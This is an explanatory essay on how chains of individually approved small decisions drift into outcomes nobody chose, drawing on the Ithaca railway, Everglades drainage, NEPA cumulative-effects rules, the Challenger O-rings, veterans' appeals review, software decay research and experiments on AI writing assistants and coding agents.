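A change that nobody chose can happen even when no agency is pursuing its own agenda. The standard example comes from *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966) by Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University in Ithaca, New York. The passenger railway was the only reliable way to get to Ithaca in all weathers, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. The railway could not cover its costs and, according to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), closed the line in May 1959.

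A traveller who took the bus on a sunny day assumed, correctly, that one fare would not decide the railway's future. But the railway had to make an all-or-nothing decision based on total fares, which did not include the value of having a train as a backup in a snowstorm. Suppose, with invented figures, that the service cost $300,000 a year and sold $150,000 of tickets, and that 10,000 residents would each have paid another $20 a year to keep it as a standby. Their $200,000 would have more than covered the shortfall, but they had no way to pay it because the railway sold only journeys.

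Kahn's test was to ask what each resident would have pledged every year in prepaid tickets to keep the service. If the sum exceeded what they actually spent, the closure was to that extent a market failure. He answered the question by what he called an introspective experiment, so the evidence that Ithaca was willing to pay for its train is one economist's sense of what he would have paid himself. Later accounts are more definite. The ecologist Odum (1982) wrote in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* that most of the inhabitants would have preferred to keep the service, which Kahn had not measured.

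Odum applied the idea to land and water. Between 1950 and 1970, almost half of the marshland on the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared as owners converted hundreds of small tracts to other uses. In Florida, people kept adding drainage canals, roads, retirement villages and wells for Miami's drinking water, one at a time. Less surface water then reached Everglades National Park each year, droughts became more severe and fires burned hotter. Odum wrote that nobody had chosen any of this and that it was not clear how anyone could reverse it.

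The Everglades are a less pure example than he suggested. In 1948 Congress authorised a huge system of canals and levees to control floods in central and southern Florida, and the engineers intended it to move water. Much of the damage therefore came from one big decision, and a careful review of that plan might have caught its harmful side effects. The marshes are more like the insurer's files, because an official asked about one small tract would be right to think that filling it made little difference to the coast.

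Odum wanted higher levels of government to take charge of the whole, but he was pessimistic that they would. Agencies got caught up in their own procedures and left decisions to lower levels by default, and politicians find it easier to decide about one tract of land than to adopt a regional plan.

### A legal duty to add up the effects

American law already contained one attempt to make someone assess the combined effects of separate actions. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires a federal agency to write a detailed statement before it takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, an advisory body in the President's office, issued regulations under the Act that required every federal agency to consider a project's effects together with those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future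 actions, whoever took them. The Council explained that cumulative effects could come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over a period of time". The regulations also prohibited agencies from making a project look insignificant by splitting it into small parts.

Whoever proposed one more canal thus had to account for the others. In effect, the Council had built an aggregate check into the review of each step. One weakness was that NEPA is procedural, so an agency could describe severe cumulative damage and then go ahead anyway. Another was that separate statements for each project may repeat much of the same regional analysis, and each omission is something to sue over. In May 2025 the Supreme Court complained in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a dispute about a planned railway in Utah, that agencies afraid of lawsuits were taking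 more and more time to write longer and longer statements. It told lower courts to defer substantially to agencies' reasonable conclusions. It also held that the railway's regulator did not have to study separate oil projects that the line might encourage.

Since then the federal government has dismantled most of the requirement. The Council dropped cumulative effects from its regulations in 2020 and restored them in 2022. On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 order that the Council had relied on for its authority to bind other agencies. The Council then withdrew the regulations entirely, effective 11 April 2025 according to the White House's *CEQ Fixes Decades-Long Permitting Failure Through Deregulation* (2026). It received about 108,000 comments, most of them form letters and about 457 of them unique. The Council on Environmental Quality's final rule of 8 January 2026, *Removal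 of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), responded to the substantive comments and made no changes to the regulations' removal.

Individual agencies have rewritten their procedures to match. The Interior Department rescinded over 80% of its NEPA regulations in February 2026 and, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*, removed the requirement to analyse direct, indirect and cumulative effects. The Agriculture Department finalised its new procedures in April 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*.

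NEPA remains in force, and an agency may still study cumulative effects, but no government-wide rule now requires it to add small effects together. Small actions are also easier to exempt from detailed study. Under the 1978 regulations, an agency could exempt a category of actions only if they had no significant effect "individually or cumulatively". Congress's 2023 amendments to the Act define an exempt category as one that normally has no significant effect, without mentioning accumulation.

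The same amendments let an agency analyse a whole programme once and generally rely on that analysis for five years. This may be a better place to add up the effects of many projects than each project's own statement. It is hard to say how much damage the old requirement prevented, because it applied to all federal agencies at once and left no comparison group.

### Seals that passed every review

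In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used documents and interviews to reconstruct how NASA's managers repeatedly reviewed the same component. Each of the space shuttle's two booster rockets consisted of segments, and pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. The designers expected no gas to damage the rings. After the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eaten about a twentieth of an inch into a ring about a quarter of an inch thick.

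They tested deliberately damaged rings and found that a ring would still seal with deeper damage than any they had seen. Each joint also had a second ring as a backup, so they classed the erosion as an acceptable risk. Before every launch, a *flight readiness review* passed through four levels of management, from the contractor up to NASA headquarters, and managers at every level could ask about the erosion.

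Vaughan repeatedly found the same sequence. Evidence of trouble appeared, engineers formally acknowledged that the risk was higher than they had thought, they analysed it, managers formally accepted it, and the shuttle flew. When damage appeared again, the engineers could point to the damage that earlier reviews had accepted. After a cold-weather launch in January 1985, they found that hot gas had blown past the first ring in two joints. On a flight that April, gas burned through the first ring of another joint and damaged the backup. NASA then imposed a formal launch constraint because of the problem, but waived it for every flight that followed.

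Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. Reviewers judged each flight against the last one they had accepted, so the baseline kept moving. The earlier acceptances also became an argument against caution. On the evening before the launch of 28 January 1986, the contractor's engineers advised against flying with the joints colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature in their experience. NASA managers objected that this amounted to a new launch criterion, which earlier reviews had not included. The contractor's management withdrew the advice. A joint failed, the shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died.

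The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, compared the managers' reasoning to Russian roulette, because they took each safe flight as a sign that the next one would be safe too. Vaughan argued that the managers mostly followed their rules and that following them led to the accident, which is a more worrying explanation for anyone who relies on review. Other accounts put more weight on schedule pressure and on the individuals who overruled their engineers.

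Reviewers came to accept more ring damage as normal. The damage itself did not build up as marsh loss does, because each launch used new rings. A single review could have caught the change in what reviewers accepted by checking it against the original requirement. The insurer's auditor cannot catch the two per cent this way.

Vaughan also picked a case because it ended in disaster. Engineers routinely accept small anomalies on the strength of tests, and they are often right. But at NASA, accepting anomalies ended in disaster a second time. The shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing. Investigators found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions for which they had pictures. The design did not allow any foam loss, but managers had come to treat it as a routine maintenance matter.

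### A randomised test of extra review

The Board of Veterans' Appeals, an American agency, unintentionally produced unusually good evidence on whether another layer of review helps. Disasters don't provide such evidence, because nobody knows how the same decisions would have gone both with and without the extra layer. The Board decides appeals from veterans dissatisfied with the government's decision on their benefits, mostly for disabilities. Historically, about 90 judges decided about 50,000 cases a year. A veteran who disagrees with the Board can go to a separate court, which may reverse the decision or *remand* it, sending the case back for more work.

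From 2003 to 2016 the Board picked 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions at random for an extra check by full-time staff attorneys. When the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before it went out. Because the selection was random, any later difference between checked and unchecked cases should come from the check itself. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared the two groups using records of nearly 600,000 cases. The extra review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court sent cases back. The sample was large enough to detect a small effect. Even with only 30,000 checked cases, a one-percentage-point difference in either rate would have been more than three standard errors.

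The attorneys were apparently good at their jobs, so the likely explanation is what the Board asked them to do. The Board used their findings to calculate an "accuracy rate" that it reported to Congress, and each error they flagged lowered the rate. For over a decade, the reported rate was between 91% and 95%. In SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, Ho and Marcus, two of the researchers, write that the team found inadequate explanations at one-sixth the rate the court did in the same decisions. According to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019), when the team had passed a decision as free of error and the veteran appealed, the court still sent it back nearly three-quarters of the time.

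That figure does not mean that three-quarters of all the Board's decisions were wrong, because veterans choose which cases to appeal and the court often objects to a poor explanation when the outcome may have been right. Still, Congress treated the accuracy rate as a measurement of the Board's work as a whole, although it only added up lenient verdicts on single cases, a problem that a larger sample would not have fixed.

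The Board kept much of the system. *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a report by GAO, the office that audits agencies for Congress, found that the court had sent back about 80% of appealed decisions over three years. The Board's reviewers looked only for "undebatable" errors. A majority of the reviewers and their chief had to agree that an error met that standard, and the judge could still leave it in. By that standard, the insurer's low offers would all count as correct. GAO also found that the Board did not check whether its judges decided consistently, which is the same problem as in the case of the two neighbours with the burst pipe. GAO recommended that the Board study the question, and this was the only one of its four recommendations that the Board rejected.

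*Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), a draft report for a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, explains why correcting single cases tends not to improve a system. In many programmes only people whose claims fail can appeal, so nobody checks the approvals. Some claimants cannot afford a lawyer. Even when a court corrects an agency, the agency may not apply the correction to other cases. By the early 2000s, the Social Security Administration had learned that its judges' decisions were sent back for largely the same reasons each year, and that being corrected had done little to change the judges' behaviour.

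In the 1970s, the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw made an argument that applies directly to approving every step. An agency that reviews all of its decisions fixes each error as it finds it, so it feels less pressure to ask why the errors occur. An agency that reviews only a sample can't fix every error this way, so it has more reason to look for causes. This was Mashaw's judgement about incentives, and he had no experiment to support it. If he was right, an organisation where a person approves every AI suggestion might be slower than others to examine the AI system itself.

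Reviewing totals can also put improper pressure on the people who decide individual cases. In 1984 a federal court criticised a Social Security review programme for its "unjustifiable preoccupation with allowance rates", the share of claims that judges granted. The court suggested that the agency was using the programme to push those rates down. An insurer that monitored average payments could similarly push its clerks to pay less.

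### When small steps are the better method

In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), Charles Lindblom defended making policy through small changes. He argued that nobody has enough information to do what planning textbooks ask of officials, which is to rank all their values, list every possible policy, predict every consequence and choose the best. But people who disagree about values can often agree on a particular small change. So officials compare a few options that differ slightly from the present policy, choose one, watch what happens and choose again.

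Lindblom thought that this worked better than trying to plan everything. The effects of a small change are easier to predict because it resembles earlier ones. Officials can test a prediction before taking the next step and correct mistakes fairly quickly. They can even ignore some consequences, because in a society with many agencies and interest groups, someone else is usually looking after whatever they neglect. Odum wanted a person or an agency to keep the whole in view, but Lindblom thought that competition among partial views often protects the whole better than any single mind could.

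For that to hold, people must be able to reverse a step, those it harms must notice and have some power to object, and the results must appear in time to act on them. Ithaca's travellers could not restore their railway by buying individual tickets. NASA got results after every flight, but engineers could not tell from a scorched ring how close they had come to losing a shuttle. The court reviewed the Board's decisions and raised objections, but the decisions still didn't improve, because the Board dealt with those objections mostly one case at a time.

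Lindblom himself acknowledged that the method has no built-in protection for every value that matters, and that officials may miss an excellent policy because no chain of small steps leads to it. Yehezkel Dror argued in 1964 that small changes are enough only while present policy is broadly satisfactory and both the problems and the means of dealing with them change slowly. Amitai Etzioni objected in 1967 that nothing in the method guides how the small steps add up, so they may lead in a circle, as the three managers' votes on the claims manual nearly did.

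The insurer only partly meets Lindblom's conditions. It can change the AI system's drafts tomorrow, whereas NASA and the Everglades planners could not correct their mistakes so quickly. But the claimants, who have the strongest interest in objecting, cannot know that an unaided clerk would have offered more, and the managers see no result until somebody pools or re-prices the files.

### How AI suggestions differ from officials

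The agency in the model wants 6, works out what the House and the President will tolerate, and stops there. A lean in an AI system's drafts may have no purpose. It could come from old claims in the training data or from a badly worded instruction. Nothing would then keep it within the range that at least one powerful person likes, so it could take the insurer somewhere that both the finance director and the head of customer service would reject. A lean without a purpose is also easier to correct, because nobody will defend it once someone measures it. The difference between the agency and the AI system would shrink if the insurer trained the system on which drafts its clerks approved, because training would then favour whatever gets past the clerks, which is roughly what the agency achieves by calculation.

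Reviewers who work faster also have less chance to notice a trend. Challenger's final launch came after 24 successful flights in just under five years, so someone had months between many of the reviews to reread the original requirement. The insurer's clerks approve 24 drafts about every three minutes. At that pace, a clerk may also pay less attention to each draft over time, as reviewers of AI-written code seem to do.

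Finally, the Board's 90 judges each had their own habits, whereas all of the insurer's drafts share one model's tendencies. But the insurer can also correct those tendencies in one place. It can run last year's claims through this year's version of its AI system and compare the two offers for every file, which the Board could never do with its judges.

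## Precedents in software built from many reviewed changes

Software teams keep better records than NASA or the Board of Veterans' Appeals did. The system that stores their code also logs every change, with its author, its date and usually a reason, so researchers can measure the combined effect of thousands of approved changes years later. They did much of this work before AI coding tools came into use, on code that people had written.

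### Lehman's laws

In 1969 Meir Lehman studied programming at IBM, hoping to make it more effective. The company took little notice, but the study started a field of research. In 1974 he stated three laws of software evolution based on one product, the OS/360 operating system. By 1996 he had revised them and added five more. He based the laws on patterns he saw in data, not on mathematical proof.

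The 1996 laws cover programs that reflect some human activity, as the insurer's claims software does. According to the law of continuing change, people must keep adapting such a program or it becomes less and less satisfactory. According to the law of increasing complexity, each adaptation makes the program more complex and harder to change, unless someone works to prevent this. A 1980 model divided a team's effort into *progressive* work, which adds features, and *antiregressive* work, which keeps the program well structured and documented.

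*The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) reviews four decades of attempts to test those laws. All nine of the main studies of open-source software supported the law of continuing change. Eight of the nine contradicted the law of increasing complexity, and the exception was a qualitative review of eight projects. Herraiz and colleagues concluded that the complexity law does not hold for open-source software.

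The evidence against it is weaker than that count suggests, because five of the eight studies measured only size. They reasoned that code should grow more slowly as it gets harder to change, and found that growth in projects such as the Linux operating-system kernel was accelerating. But a project that attracts more programmers can grow faster even while each change becomes harder.

Israeli and Feitelson (2010) measured the complexity of Linux by counting the independent paths through each function. The average fell over time, mainly because programmers kept adding small, simple functions. If a program has 1,000 functions with an average of ten paths and its programmers add 1,000 functions with two paths each, the average drops to six, although the old functions are no simpler. Small functions are usually easier to read, so the fall may still be an improvement. But the measure leaves out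 how the functions depend on each other.

The law's "unless" clause also makes it hard to refute, since complexity may have stayed low in Linux because people did the work. A study by Pirzada (1988) of early versions of the Unix operating system fits this reading. Unix had split into research, academic and commercial branches, and only the commercial one slowed down as its complexity grew, which Pirzada blamed on commercial pressure. Three branches are a small sample, but the comparison is more useful than most because they started from the same code.

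### A telephone switch after fifteen years

Eick, Graves and colleagues, in *Does Code Decay?* (2001), examined the software for a telephone switching system that was more than fifteen years old. More than 10,000 developers had worked on its roughly 100 million lines of source code. Developers submitted changes as *modification requests*, and code inspections and system tests followed. Colleagues had therefore checked the changes, and the process was more formal than today's pull request reviews.

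Eick and colleagues called code *decayed* if it was harder to change than it should be, in cost, time or the quality of the result. Decayed code can still work correctly and even gain value, since the changes that cause decay also add features. They analysed one subsystem with about 100 modules (groups of related files), 2,500 files and 27,000 modification requests.

In a well-organised program, a programmer can usually make a change in one place. Fewer than 2% of modification requests touched more than one file in 1989, but more than 5% did by 1996. Because about 95% of changes still stayed inside a single file, a reviewer would have seen little unusual in any week's work. With the auditor's test from the insurance example, telling 2% from 5% takes nearly 600 changes from each period, far more than the average of 54 that each of the subsystem's 500 or so developers made over its whole history.

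The researchers also mapped which modules developers tended to change together. At the end of 1988 the map showed two separate clusters, as the designers had intended. By the end of 1989 the clusters had mostly merged, and by 1996 none were visible. A measure of their separation fell from 6.43 to 3.77 during 1989, then to 3.56 by 1996. Most of the breakdown therefore happened within about a year. The share of multi-file changes was at its lowest at that time, so someone who tracked only that share would have missed the breakdown.

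*Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History* (1998) reports that a module's history is generally more useful for predicting faults than a snapshot of its code. The number of times developers had changed a module predicted its faults better than its size did, and adding standard measures of complexity did not improve the predictions. Recent, large changes were the best predictors. In one model, code a year older than otherwise similar code had about two-thirds as many faults. A reviewer who sees only the current code and the proposed edit lacks that history unless the review tool supplies it.

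Eick and colleagues cautioned that some of the spread in changes could reflect growth in the subsystem. One of the organisations involved had also switched from assigning an owner to each module to assigning an owner to each feature, who then edited whatever modules it required. That alone could have produced more changes that crossed module boundaries. Their evidence that changes touching more files took more work was suggestive but not conclusive, and it covered only 54 features. They found no dramatic, widespread decay, and developers could still add new features.

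### What reviewers notice

Some developers want code review to stop a program's structure from declining. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird watched 17 Microsoft developers review code, classified 570 review comments and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the most common reason for doing reviews, and assessing the high-level design was among the others. In practice, comments about defects were a small proportion of the total and mostly concerned small, low-level logic errors. Reviews also spread knowledge of the code, kept colleagues aware of each other's work and led to better solutions, but a team can get all of these benefits without anyone looking at the direction of the codebase.

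The *architecture* of a program is the way its main parts divide the work and depend on each other. Paixao, Krinke and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Code Review on Architectural Changes*, measured it before and after the changes in 18,400 reviews from seven open-source systems. They read all 731 reviews in which it had changed significantly. Developers discussed the effect on the architecture in only 31% of these, so in about 500 reviews nobody discussed it. The researchers took this to mean that developers were often unaware of the effect, though some may have settled the design elsewhere, as Google's engineers do for new projects.

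When reviewers did comment on architecture, authors acted on the comments in 73% of cases, and the final code tended to improve more. That is good evidence that reviewers can protect the architecture if they notice a threat to it. In another 3,440 reviews, the measurements changed by less than the researchers' threshold for a significant change. Nobody read those reviews, although a slow drift would consist of such small changes.

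Uchôa, Barbosa and colleagues, in *How Does Modern Code Review Impact Software Design Degradation?* (2020), studied smaller changes in the same seven systems. A program counted 27 kinds of warning sign, such as overlong functions and unexplained numbers, before and after every revision in 14,971 reviews. Most reviews had little or no effect on the counts. In reviews where the counts rose and fell, they often ended higher than they began, even when the participants cared about design.

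In one of those reviews, 16 revisions passed before anyone mentioned the structure of the code. A reviewer then objected to a design choice, and the author disagreed. The reviewer had understood the change and raised a valid kind of objection, but did not insist, because one design choice was hardly worth arguing over. By the end, the number of warning signs in the two files had risen from 60 to 73.

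Uchôa and colleagues also found that long discussions were associated with more degradation. Difficult changes probably cause both, so this does not mean that discussion harms code. Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues (2019) had a more encouraging result in *On The Effect Of Code Review On Code Smells*, which covered over 21,000 reviews in seven Java projects. Reviews with active participation were more likely to reduce the severity of such warning signs, which programmers call *code smells*.

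The most direct counterevidence comes from two large projects in OpenStack, a family of open-source programs for running cloud computing. *Symptoms of Architecture Erosion in Code Reviews* (2022) reports a manual check of 21,274 comments, which found 502 that discussed damage to the architecture. Most of the reviews that identified such damage helped to remove it. Mentions became less frequent over time, which the paper interprets as a sign that the architecture was becoming stable. But mentions would also decline if reviewers had grown used to a worse architecture, and only measuring the code itself could distinguish the two explanations.

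Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün (2024), in *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (LGTM stands for "looks good to me"), found that 64.7% of pull requests in five large projects had reviews without comments. When they inspected reviews by hand, superficial ones were 3.5 times as common among those without comments as among the others. Pull request authors also added more changes after approval when the review had no comments. But there was no significant difference in how often the associated issues had to be reopened, so reviews without comments did not clearly lead to worse fixes, and a reviewer can read a small, clean change carefully and have nothing to add.

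### Why each shortcut can be reasonable

*Technical debt* is the future work created by a shortcut in code. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the comparison with borrowing in 1992. A team that takes a shortcut delivers sooner, but every later change takes extra work, the "interest" on the debt, until someone replaces the shortcut with a proper solution.

Suppose the insurer's claims software needs a different deadline for one region. Building a proper table of deadlines takes five days and writing a special exception takes two, but the exception makes each later change to that part of the software take half a day longer. The team expects four of those changes before the next release, which adds two days. The exception still saves a day by then, so the reviewer is right to approve it for that release.

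If the team makes the same choice once in each of ten releases, each shortcut saves three days and adds two days of extra work, a net saving of one day within its own release. But the old exceptions stay in the software, so the extra work grows from two days in the first release to four in the second and 20 in the tenth. Over the ten releases, the shortcuts save 30 days and add 110 days of work. By then, removing the exceptions also takes a lot of work, because someone has to untangle all ten at once.

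The shortcut comes out ahead only because each release's manager ignores any drawbacks after the next release. Kahn's bus travellers made the same kind of choice when they went by ticket price without considering the railway's future. Uncertainty also makes the shortcut attractive, because a proper table could be wasted work if the insurer withdraws from the region next year.

The developers of the telephone switch often knew when they were choosing a clumsy solution, for instance to meet a deadline, and they labelled some of these changes "kludges". Other problems were hard to foresee. Much of the original design assumed that a telephone stays in one place, but customers later wanted mobile phones. Each adaptation added something customers would pay for, but also broke that assumption a little further.

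A shortcut that a team records and plans to fix is not drift, but shortcuts can become drift if they accumulate and nobody has approved the total. Labeling each shortcut in the log does not prevent this, because a reviewer can know that a change is a shortcut without knowing that it is the tenth in the same place.

### Code that stayed maintainable

A long series of small reviewed changes doesn't have to ruin a codebase. Linux was still growing quickly two decades after it began in 1991, when Israeli and Feitelson found that its average complexity was falling and a standard index of its maintainability was rising. Even the telephone switch could take new features after fifteen years of change.

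*Refactoring*, which means restructuring code without changing what it does, is one practice that helps. Lehman called this antiregressive work, and Eick and colleagues found suggestive evidence that it slows decay. Review alone cannot produce it, because somebody has to spend time on a change that adds no feature before reviewers can accept or reject it. This limit probably partly explains why *Predicting Design Impactful Changes in Modern Code Review* (2021) concludes that review practices alone are not enough to avoid design decay.

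Automated tests make refactoring much safer. They run the program after each change and report any behaviour that no longer matches expectations, so a programmer can rearrange tangled code with less risk of silently breaking it. Ordinary tests do not check whether the code is tidy, but teams can also write automated rules about its architecture.

Ownership gives someone a reason to object to the tenth exception even when the previous nine were acceptable. Each part of Linux has named maintainers who decide which changes to pass on, and the project's founder, Linus Torvalds, still has a strong influence over the whole. Owner approval at Google has a similar purpose. An owner who has looked after a component for years remembers its earlier state, which partly corrects for a moving baseline, as long as the owner stays in the job and has time to think.

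A software executive who blogs as apenwarr (2026) argues in *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower* that reviewers should try to make their own comments unnecessary. Reviewers of Go programs, for example, no longer argue about spacing, because a tool formats the code for everyone. In his view, extra layers of review hide the causes of defects, much as Mashaw feared correcting every case would in a government agency. This is one practitioner's opinion, written with AI-generated code in mind, but the formatting tool predates that code by years.

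These practices are common in projects that lasted, but the studies do not isolate their effects. Researchers also mostly study projects that survived, since a project that became impossible to change in its fourth year is unlikely to be studied in its fifteenth. Eick and colleagues mention anecdotal reports of systems that did become impossible to change.

### The trend before AI

AI cannot have caused the telephone switch's modules to merge, about 500 architectural changes to go undiscussed, or Unix's commercial branch to slow down. A codebase that has grown more complex since its team adopted an AI tool may only be continuing an earlier trend. From 1989 to 1996, when people wrote and inspected all of the telephone switch's code, the share of changes that touched multiple files grew by an average of about 14% a year. If a team saw the same growth in its first year with Cursor, an AI code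 editor, it would need its own earlier figures, or those of similar teams without the tool, to tell whether Cursor had contributed.

Gön and colleagues found that about 65% of pull requests in ordinary projects pass without comment, so a similar rate for an AI system's pull requests would not be unusual. A higher rate could simply mean that the AI system's changes are smaller or simpler than the ones people write, so a fair test of reviewers would compare AI and human changes of similar size in the same codebase.

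## Controlled experiments on suggestions and on repeated changes

A project's log cannot show how the project would have developed without an AI system. Researchers can make that comparison in an experiment because they decide who works with one. But the experiments are short, covering an essay, a programming task or two, or at most sixty changes to a small application, whereas the insurer's clerks approve 4,000 drafts every day.

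### People who accept suggestions

In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. They argued for that side more often, and their own opinions leaned the same way in a survey afterwards. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser gave some writers of very short stories ideas from a language model. Readers rated these stories as more creative, but the stories also resembled each other more than those written without the model. An editor reading them one at a time would have had good reason to accept any of them, because the similarity showed only when the stories were compared.

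Both teams used models that are now several generations old. More recent work looks more closely at how people decide what to accept. *Reactive Writers* (2026) split the logs of 1,291 writing sessions into small units and compared the topics an AI assistant suggested with the topics of the finished texts. Some participants had an assistant with a positive slant, which often suggested passages about global connectivity, and others had a critical one, which often suggested passages about addiction, bullying and loneliness. The topics people wrote about shifted with the assistant they had.

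These writers included suggestions they agreed with rather than accepting whatever appeared on the screen. How much protection this gives depends on how strict they are. A strict writer keeps only points she would have wanted to make anyway, while a lenient one keeps anything she does not object to, which for most people includes many points they would never have thought to raise.

A writer who accepts only suggestions she agrees with can still end up with an essay that misrepresents her views. Suppose she believes five things in favour of social media and five against it, and has room for six points. On her own she might choose three of each. If an assistant suggests only the five criticisms, and she accepts them all and adds one favourable point, she will agree with every sentence, but the essay will be much more critical than she is. A committee that votes on proposals one at a time has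 the same weakness if somebody else chooses the proposals. The writer is better placed than the insurer's clerks because she can reread the whole essay before she finishes.

Many people barely edit what an AI system writes for them. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes an experiment with a sample of 1,501 British adults that matched the census on age, gender and race. Each participant gave an opinion on three political propositions, first as a rating from 0 to 100, then as bullet points with reasons, and finally as a paragraph of at least 100 words. For each proposition, Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT received one of these three versions and wrote a paragraph based on it. The researchers then asked the participants to edit that paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

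Participants edited the model's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most edits were minor. The median edited paragraph scored 0.96 for similarity to the original, where 1 means the texts are identical. The share of edited paragraphs stayed below 30% for every kind of input, even when participants gave the model only a number between 0 and 100 and it supplied all the reasons.

Some of those paragraphs may have expressed the participant's opinion well. Participants had already written their own version, so they knew what they thought. They also had less at stake than a caseworker who signs a letter, and some may have just wanted to finish. The experiment therefore doesn't show that professionals would edit as rarely.

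It does give a sense of how much editing would be needed to remove a shared bias. If the insurer's clerks edited 23% of the drafts and each edit removed the two per cent lean completely, the average shortfall would fall from £60 to about £46 per claim, or about £46 million over a million files. To remove the lean, the clerks would have to correct nearly every draft.

### Agents that extend their own code

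*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to code when an AI agent repeatedly extends its own earlier work. No person approved the agents' changes, so this is only indirect evidence about what happens when people approve each step.

The benchmark has 36 programming problems and 196 checkpoints, with three to eight checkpoints per problem. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from a description. At each later one, it receives new requirements and must extend its existing code to meet them. It sees that code but not the earlier conversation. The descriptions specify what the program must do but not how to organise it, and the researchers check the result with tests that the agent never sees.

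One of the problems is to build a tool that searches code. It handles only Python files at first, and later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, searches for patterns in the structure of code, automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters assumptions about Python through its program at the first checkpoint has to rewrite much of it at the second and fifth, while an agent that keeps the rules for each language separate can simply add new ones.

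Orlanski and colleagues measured whether the complexity of the code was piling up in a few functions, which they called *erosion*. (They also measured *verbosity*, the share of lines that are redundant or duplicated.) Let CC(f) be the number of independent paths through a function f, which is one more than the number of decisions in it, and let SLOC(f) be its number of lines of code. Each function has a complexity mass,

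mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f),

and erosion is the share of the program's total mass that lies in functions with more than ten paths:

erosion = (mass of all functions with CC above 10) ÷ (mass of all functions).

Suppose part of the insurer's claims software has three functions, and a programmer has to add four special deadlines. The programmer can add them to the function that already sets deadlines or put them in a new function.

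| Function | Mass before | Cases added to the deadline function | Cases in a new function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the deadline | 8 × √25 = 40 | 12 × √36 = 72 | 40 |
| Check the policy | 6 × √16 = 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Prepare the letter | 4 × √9 = 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Special deadlines | none | none | 5 × √9 = 15 |
| Total mass | 76 | 108 | 91 |
| Erosion | 0 | 72 ÷ 108 = 0.67 | 0 |

Both versions handle the same cases. A reviewer of the first version would see four short, correct conditions in the function that already contained the others, which is a natural place for them. The example also shows that the measure jumps at its cutoff, because a function counts in full as soon as it has an eleventh path. Orlanski and colleagues also tried cutoffs of 8 and 12, and their conclusions about what erosion predicts did not change.

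They tested 15 models. Erosion rose between the first and last checkpoints in 77% of the runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of functions with at least ten paths grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run by Anthropic's Opus 4.7, the program's main function grew from 38 lines with 13 paths to 240 lines with 92 paths over eight checkpoints, becoming more complex at each one. By the end it handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, where one shared routine would have been enough. Each pair is easy to read, so the problem would not have been that individual steps were hard to understand.

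For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python projects on GitHub, sampling up to 30 changes from each project's history. Average erosion was 0.34 in the projects' latest versions and 0.68 in the agents' code. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human histories they could compare, against 77% for the agents, and it rose about five times faster per step for the agents.

That last comparison is rough. Each checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small new program, while the sampled changes in a human project may be months apart and belong to a codebase with thousands of functions. Human programmers working through the same 36 problems would have been a better control group, but nobody knows how fast erosion would have risen in their code. The 77% doesn't depend on the human projects, so it is more reliable than the fivefold difference.

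Orlanski and colleagues also tried to prevent the decline with better instructions. One prompt listed patterns to avoid, such as heavy nesting and functions that do too much. Another told agents to plan first and tidy up at the end. With the first prompt, average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from 0.51 to 0.28 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.64 to 0.42 for GPT-5.3 Codex. But the prompts mostly improved the starting point, and the code generally got worse at the same rate afterwards. The exception was GPT-5.4 with the first prompt, whose code improved from start to finish.

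Starting with less erosion still helps. Without the prompts, erosion rose by an average of about 0.026 per checkpoint, so a reduction of 0.2 makes up for seven or eight checkpoints, roughly the length of the longest problems. In a codebase that keeps changing for years, though, the advantage would run out if erosion kept rising at the same rate. With the first prompt, GPT-5.5 had less erosion than the average human project, but it passed fewer of the hidden tests than it did without the prompt.

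After most steps, the program had at least one fault that a reviewer with the right tests would have caught, so these results don't show sound steps adding up to an unsound program. A checkpoint counts as strictly solved only if the program passes every test for it and for all earlier checkpoints. The best agent, GPT-5.5, strictly solved 14.8% of checkpoints, and no agent got through a whole problem without a failure. However, GPT-5.5 passed the core tests, which cover what the description spells out, at 66.8% of checkpoints, so a reviewer who ran only those tests could have approved about two-thirds of its steps.

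The harm from erosion is also uncertain. The correlation between a program's erosion at one checkpoint and the agent's pass rate at the next was −0.018, practically zero. Erosion's correlation with the cost of the next checkpoint was 0.17, much weaker than the 0.50 for the program's length. Eight checkpoints may be too few for a tangled structure to cause problems, since the insurer's ten shortcuts caused them only after several releases. AI agents may also cope with long functions better than people do.

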